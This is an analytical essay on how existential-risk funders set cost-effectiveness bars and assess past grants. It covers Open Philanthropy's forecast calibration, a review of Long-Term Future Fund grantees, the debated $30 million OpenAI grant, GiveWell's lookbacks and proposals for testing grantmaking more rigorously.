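A funder that expects a much larger budget next year should lower its bar now. If the invented field spends $100 million this year and $400 million next year, it removes 28.75 basis points of risk in total. If it spends $250 million in each year, it removes 32.5, because it no longer rejects projects that cost $20 million per basis point this year and then funds projects that cost $80 million per basis point the next. Coefficient did something similar in global health when it raised its 2026 support for GiveWell's recommended programmes from $175 million to $1 billion,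 partly because it expected more money from other donors later.

A bar based only on dollars can also mislead a funder short of staff. Suppose a $10 million grant removes risk at $50 million per basis point and takes 100 hours to investigate, while a $200,000 grant removes risk at $10 million per basis point and takes 50 hours. The small grant removes five times as much risk per dollar, but the large one removes five times as much per hour of the grantmaker's time. A funder with plenty of money and too few grantmakers will reasonably choose the large grant. The applicant for the small grant can be well above the bar and still get nothing, unless a regrantor or a fund for small projects has time to look at it.

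## How have past grants turned out?

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest funder, has done somewhat better than chance at predicting what its grantees would do. Nobody knows how well it predicts the effect of a grant on existential risk, because nobody can observe that effect. The evidence consists of forecasts that staff recorded in advance, a few reviews of old grants, and arguments about well-known cases, especially its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017.

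### Forecasts recorded with the grant

According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, staff began attaching numerical forecasts to grants in early 2016 so they could later check the beliefs behind their decisions. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed the results for all the funder's causes together. By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 forecasts. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and staff had marked 743 as true or false.

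Open Philanthropy's staff were mostly well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as they predicted. Events they thought 70 to 80 percent likely, for example, happened slightly less than 70 percent of the time. But events they thought more than 90 percent likely happened only a little over half the time. There were just eight forecasts in that group, so a couple of different outcomes would have changed the rate considerably.

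Good calibration is not enough to make forecasts useful. Someone who gives every coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads is perfectly calibrated and knows nothing about the next toss. The Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average of

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. Saying 50 percent every time earns 0.25, and Open Philanthropy's staff averaged 0.217. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get about the same score by sorting events into two equal groups and giving one group 68 percent and the other 32 percent. Untrained volunteers in the first year of a large forecasting contest scored 0.21. Staff produced most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes, which may explain the modest result.

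The scores could also overstate how accurate the staff were, because the person who made a forecast usually judged whether it had come true. Another 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring, many because staff were waiting until the grant came up for renewal.

Most forecasts concerned events within a few years. For example, staff predicted whether a grantee would hire senior people within nine months, or whether an expert they trusted would think well of its work after two years. Prieto's talk *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022) includes an 80 percent forecast that GPI, a research institute, would hire at least two postdoctoral researchers. One sample forecast gave an 80 percent chance that staff would want to renew the grant. Wanting to renew would show that staff still liked the grantee, but they could be wrong about the grantee both times.

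Accurate predictions about hires and papers are weak evidence of accuracy about risk. Suppose an investigator correctly predicts that the Harbour Institute will hire two engineers and build a working virus detector within two years. The investigator has judged the team well, but the grant also depended on a guess that the detector would remove half a basis point of existential risk. That guess could be 100 times too high without affecting the investigator's score.

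Longer forecasts might come closer to what matters, but only 13 percent of Open Philanthropy's were for four or more years ahead. Older forecasts from elsewhere are little help, since Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that many past predictions of events at least ten years away were too vague to score.

GiveWell had a similar experience in global health. It made 660 forecasts about its grants between 2021 and 2023, and its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers the 198 with known results. Staff were slightly too pessimistic about unlikely events and slightly too optimistic about likely ones. They also found that their own work and their grantees' work often took longer than expected. Such delays could matter more in AI safety, where a project that finishes two years late may be too late to help.

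### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grantees

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2021) checked how grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds had turned out. Most went to individuals or small projects that had since had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched briefly for public information about each grant and compared what he found with what he thought it had been expected to achieve.

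| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| **Total** | **23** | **$803,650** |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, did at least as well as expected. If all six grants with unknown outcomes succeeded, the share would be 74 percent. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40 percent and found it intuitively disappointing, but noted that a fund making risky grants should expect many failures.

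The missing information is a serious problem because it covers more than a third of the money. Sempere followed up on some grantees who had left no trace online and found that they had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. He had at first suspected that such grantees had achieved nothing. He left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

Even a clear success was hard to connect to existential risk. The fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere graded this "more successful than expected", but he could not tell whether the videos had produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, the outcomes that mattered most.

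People who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better than newcomers. That supports asking applicants for an example of earlier work, although 23 grants are too few to show how much weight to give it.

### The $30 million for OpenAI

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, though it thought the money would probably do good too.

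Open Philanthropy reasoned that AI might transform the world within 20 years and that, if it did, OpenAI would probably be far more influential than any group that worked only on safety. A funder with a seat on OpenAI's board could encourage alignment research, prepare for policy problems and get to know leading researchers. Open Philanthropy was willing to pay a lot for a fairly small chance of a very large effect.

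Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI drew criticism immediately. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) calculated that the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that OpenAI was mainly getting an endorsement, because accepting a safety funder as a partner made it look like a safety project. Open Philanthropy disclosed that its advisers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

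OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, and its nonprofit's spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million the next year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days and Toner left. In October 2025 OpenAI reached an agreement with regulators that kept the nonprofit's board in charge of the business but made it easier for investors to profit.

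In 2017, Open Philanthropy listed questions for judging the grant later. One was whether OpenAI would still be a leading research group, and it plainly is. Another was whether the partnership would change what OpenAI did. People sympathetic to the grant have said that Karnofsky pressed OpenAI's leadership to think about safety and governance, but that legal restrictions limit what anyone can disclose. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the grant produced the main benefit used to justify it.

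Critics think the grant to OpenAI did harm. Its ten million dollars a year was about a fifth of what OpenAI's nonprofit spent in 2018, so it may have sped up the development of AI. It may also have encouraged people who cared about safety to work there on making AI more capable. One defender, who had reread correspondence from the time and talked to Karnofsky, replied that OpenAI would have existed anyway, and that without the grant it would probably have gone to investors and created its for-profit arm sooner. A critic answered that AI research is unpredictable, so extra money lets a company make more attempts before it next has to impress investors.

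If the defence is right that OpenAI did not need the money, the grant did little to speed up AI. But then Open Philanthropy paid $30 million for influence alone, which is the part of the case for the grant with the least public evidence.

The grant's value depends heavily on whether it also raised existential risk. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the board seat had a 10 percent chance of lowering the risk by 10 basis points. The $30 million grant then bought an expected reduction of one basis point. If the money and the endorsement also raised the risk by half a basis point, the price doubles to $60 million per basis point. If they raised it by a full basis point, the grant produced no net reduction.

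The events of 2023 also leave it unclear whether the grant was a good decision. Some see Altman's return as proof that the board had no real power over him. Others point out that for a few days bettors thought he might not return, so the attempt to remove him was not obviously hopeless. Still others think the grant was reasonable and the mistake came later, when people concerned about safety failed to keep their seats on the board.

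Opinions of the grant still differed in 2026. A participant in that spring's discussion about hiring grantmakers thought it looked terrible in hindsight and wanted the funder to publicly examine what went wrong. In September, Berger told Smith that Coefficient's early bets on AI had "aged really well", but he was speaking about them in general.

Christiano joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board that same month. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, but that he joined because he thought OpenAI could still reduce it significantly. The argument for Karnofsky's seat nine years earlier was similar, but a charity paid $30 million for that seat and none did for Christiano's.

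Open Philanthropy was right about how important OpenAI would become. It had much less reason to think that one board seat would let it steer a company under growing commercial pressure, and the public evidence since then suggests that it could not. The grant therefore looks poor, though confidential information could change that assessment.

### Grants that people call successes

Redwood Research is the usual example of a successful grantee. When it was new, Open Philanthropy gave it four grants totalling $9.42 million, according to a copy of the funder's records on Longterm Wiki. Coefficient gave it $36 million in November 2025, and larger support followed in 2026. OpenAI chose Redwood as one of the two main groups to analyse the Hugging Face breach. Berger told Smith that such expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

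OpenAI's decision is better evidence of Redwood's competence than the later grants, because it came from outside the circle of funders. But it does not show how much Redwood's work lowered existential risk, or whether the other group could have managed alone.

MATS, the training programme, started even smaller. Coefficient Giving traces it to a $250,000 grant in 2019 for what was then a student side project. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people and accepts only 4 to 7 percent of applicants. The growth is impressive, but a programme that selective also picks people who might have found their way into AI safety without it. (Berger, who wrote this account, notes that his wife works at MATS.)

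Both examples come from the funder's own account of its record. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving published a list of its "biggest wins", which included a malaria vaccine, reforms to allow more housing, and the early growth of AI safety, but not the OpenAI grant. Longterm Wiki lists 2,625 grants by Coefficient, and a handful of the best is not enough to work out a success rate.

Berger also wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he regretted missing chances to fund work on lead poisoning sooner. Open Philanthropy had funded people and organisations in biosecurity before Covid-19. He credited that work with some meaningful accomplishments, but thought the world's response to the pandemic had been deeply inadequate and that governments had largely failed to make the necessary reforms since. The pandemic tested biosecurity on a scale that AI safety has not faced, and the result was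 mixed. This does not show that the grants failed, because the response might have been worse without them.

Other funders have published even less systematic reviews. In *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund gives the example of Joel Becker, who began distributing its money in 2023 and later did prominent research at METR. His example shows that Manifund can spot talented people, but it doesn't show how the grants he made turned out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not appear to have published a comparable review of its grants' results.

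It is sometimes unclear what counts as success. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes a team that received a grant to work on clinical trials, produced new mathematical techniques, and then switched to AI safety after GPT-4 came out. A funder who cares about AI risk might be delighted, but the grant was awarded on an appraisal of the clinical trials work.

### How GiveWell checks old grants

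GiveWell now reviews some of its past grants in "lookbacks". Staff talk to the grantee and other people involved, collect data on what the programme did, and rebuild the cost-effectiveness model with the new information. They then compare the result with the original estimate. The first two lookbacks, published in 2025, covered grants of $17 million for childhood vaccination and $7.5 million for vitamin A supplements, both in Nigeria.

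A later review found that a 2021 grant to Fortify Health, which adds nutrients to flour, had been far more cost-effective than expected. GiveWell's *May 2026 Updates* (2026) reports that the charity increased its production of fortified flour 30-fold, reached more people than planned and spent well under budget. GiveWell gave the charity another $10 million and studied why its own first estimate had been too low.

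A speaker in GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better Webinar Transcript* (2026) called reviews of this kind extremely rare among funders. Existential-risk funders could copy most of the method by replacing their guesses about hiring, costs and publications with what actually happened, and by asking outside researchers whether anyone used the results. They would still have to guess how much a safety paper changes the chance of extinction, because nobody has evidence on this comparable to the medical studies GiveWell can use to estimate the benefits of better nutrition.

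### Luck and missing comparisons

A funder that hopes for rare large successes can learn little from a short list of results. Suppose one funder's grants each have a 10 percent chance of great success, and a less skilful funder's grants each have a 5 percent chance. After 20 grants each, the better funder has a 12 percent chance of having had no great success, and the worse one has a 64 percent chance of having had at least one. Telling the two apart reliably would take about 430 grants from each. A large programme of small grants, like the Long-Term Future Fund's, could reach that number, but a funder that makes a few very large grants could not.

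Reviews of grantees also lack a comparison with rejected applicants. If 60 percent of funded projects succeed, the grants may be the reason, or the funder may have picked people who would have succeeded anyway. The funder may even have picked badly, if 70 percent of the rejected applicants found money elsewhere and succeeded. Sempere's review could not distinguish between these possibilities, because it covered only grantees.

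### Better tests of grantmaking

Funders could track the applicants they reject, especially those who narrowly missed a grant. A single round is usually too small for a useful comparison with the winners. If grantmaking.ai compared the 33 winners of its 2026 call with the 33 applicants who came closest to winning, and about 40 percent of each group succeeded, the margin of error on the difference would be about 24 percentage points. Combining ten similar rounds would reduce it to about 7.5 points.

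A funder could compare funded and rejected applicants more fairly by choosing at random among those near the cutoff for funding. If it can't tell which of them is better, it loses little by doing this, and later differences between the two groups would mostly be due to the money. This works best for fellowships and small research grants, because a funder considering a grant to an organisation like OpenAI has no similar applicants to choose among.

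Forecasts would be more useful if staff made them in pairs, one assuming the grant is made and one assuming it isn't. Before deciding on Harbour, an investigator might put the chance of a working detector within two years at 70 percent with the grant and 40 percent without it. Whatever the funder decides, it can later check one of the two forecasts against the result. After enough decisions, it would know whether its staff overestimate how much applicants need the money. Someone other than the investigator should score the forecasts, and ideally make some of them too, because an investigator who wants a grant approved has a reason to sound confident. GiveWell has put some of its forecasts on the public platform Metaculus, where outsiders can make their own predictions and win prizes for useful comments.

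Large grants are too few to assess statistically, so they need a different test. The funder could publish a few probabilities with each grant and commit to answering its review questions on a fixed date. For its OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy published good questions but no probabilities that anyone could score. It would have learned more from a forecast of how likely Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board was to change a major decision, checked by someone with access to the confidential record, than from a general argument about influence.

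Funders can also pay for results. A funder could promise Harbour $5 million if its detector finds 95 percent of the test viruses in an independent trial. The funder would not have to judge the team in advance, and would pay nothing if the detector failed. But Harbour would need someone else to pay its costs until the detector passed, which favours applicants who already have money.

Prizes can also encourage dangerous gambles, because an organisation that makes things worse loses at most what it spent, while society bears the harm. And they require agreement on what counts as a result. Testers can check whether a detector finds the test viruses, but experts could not agree in 2016 whether MIRI's theoretical papers were an important advance or the work of a promising student.
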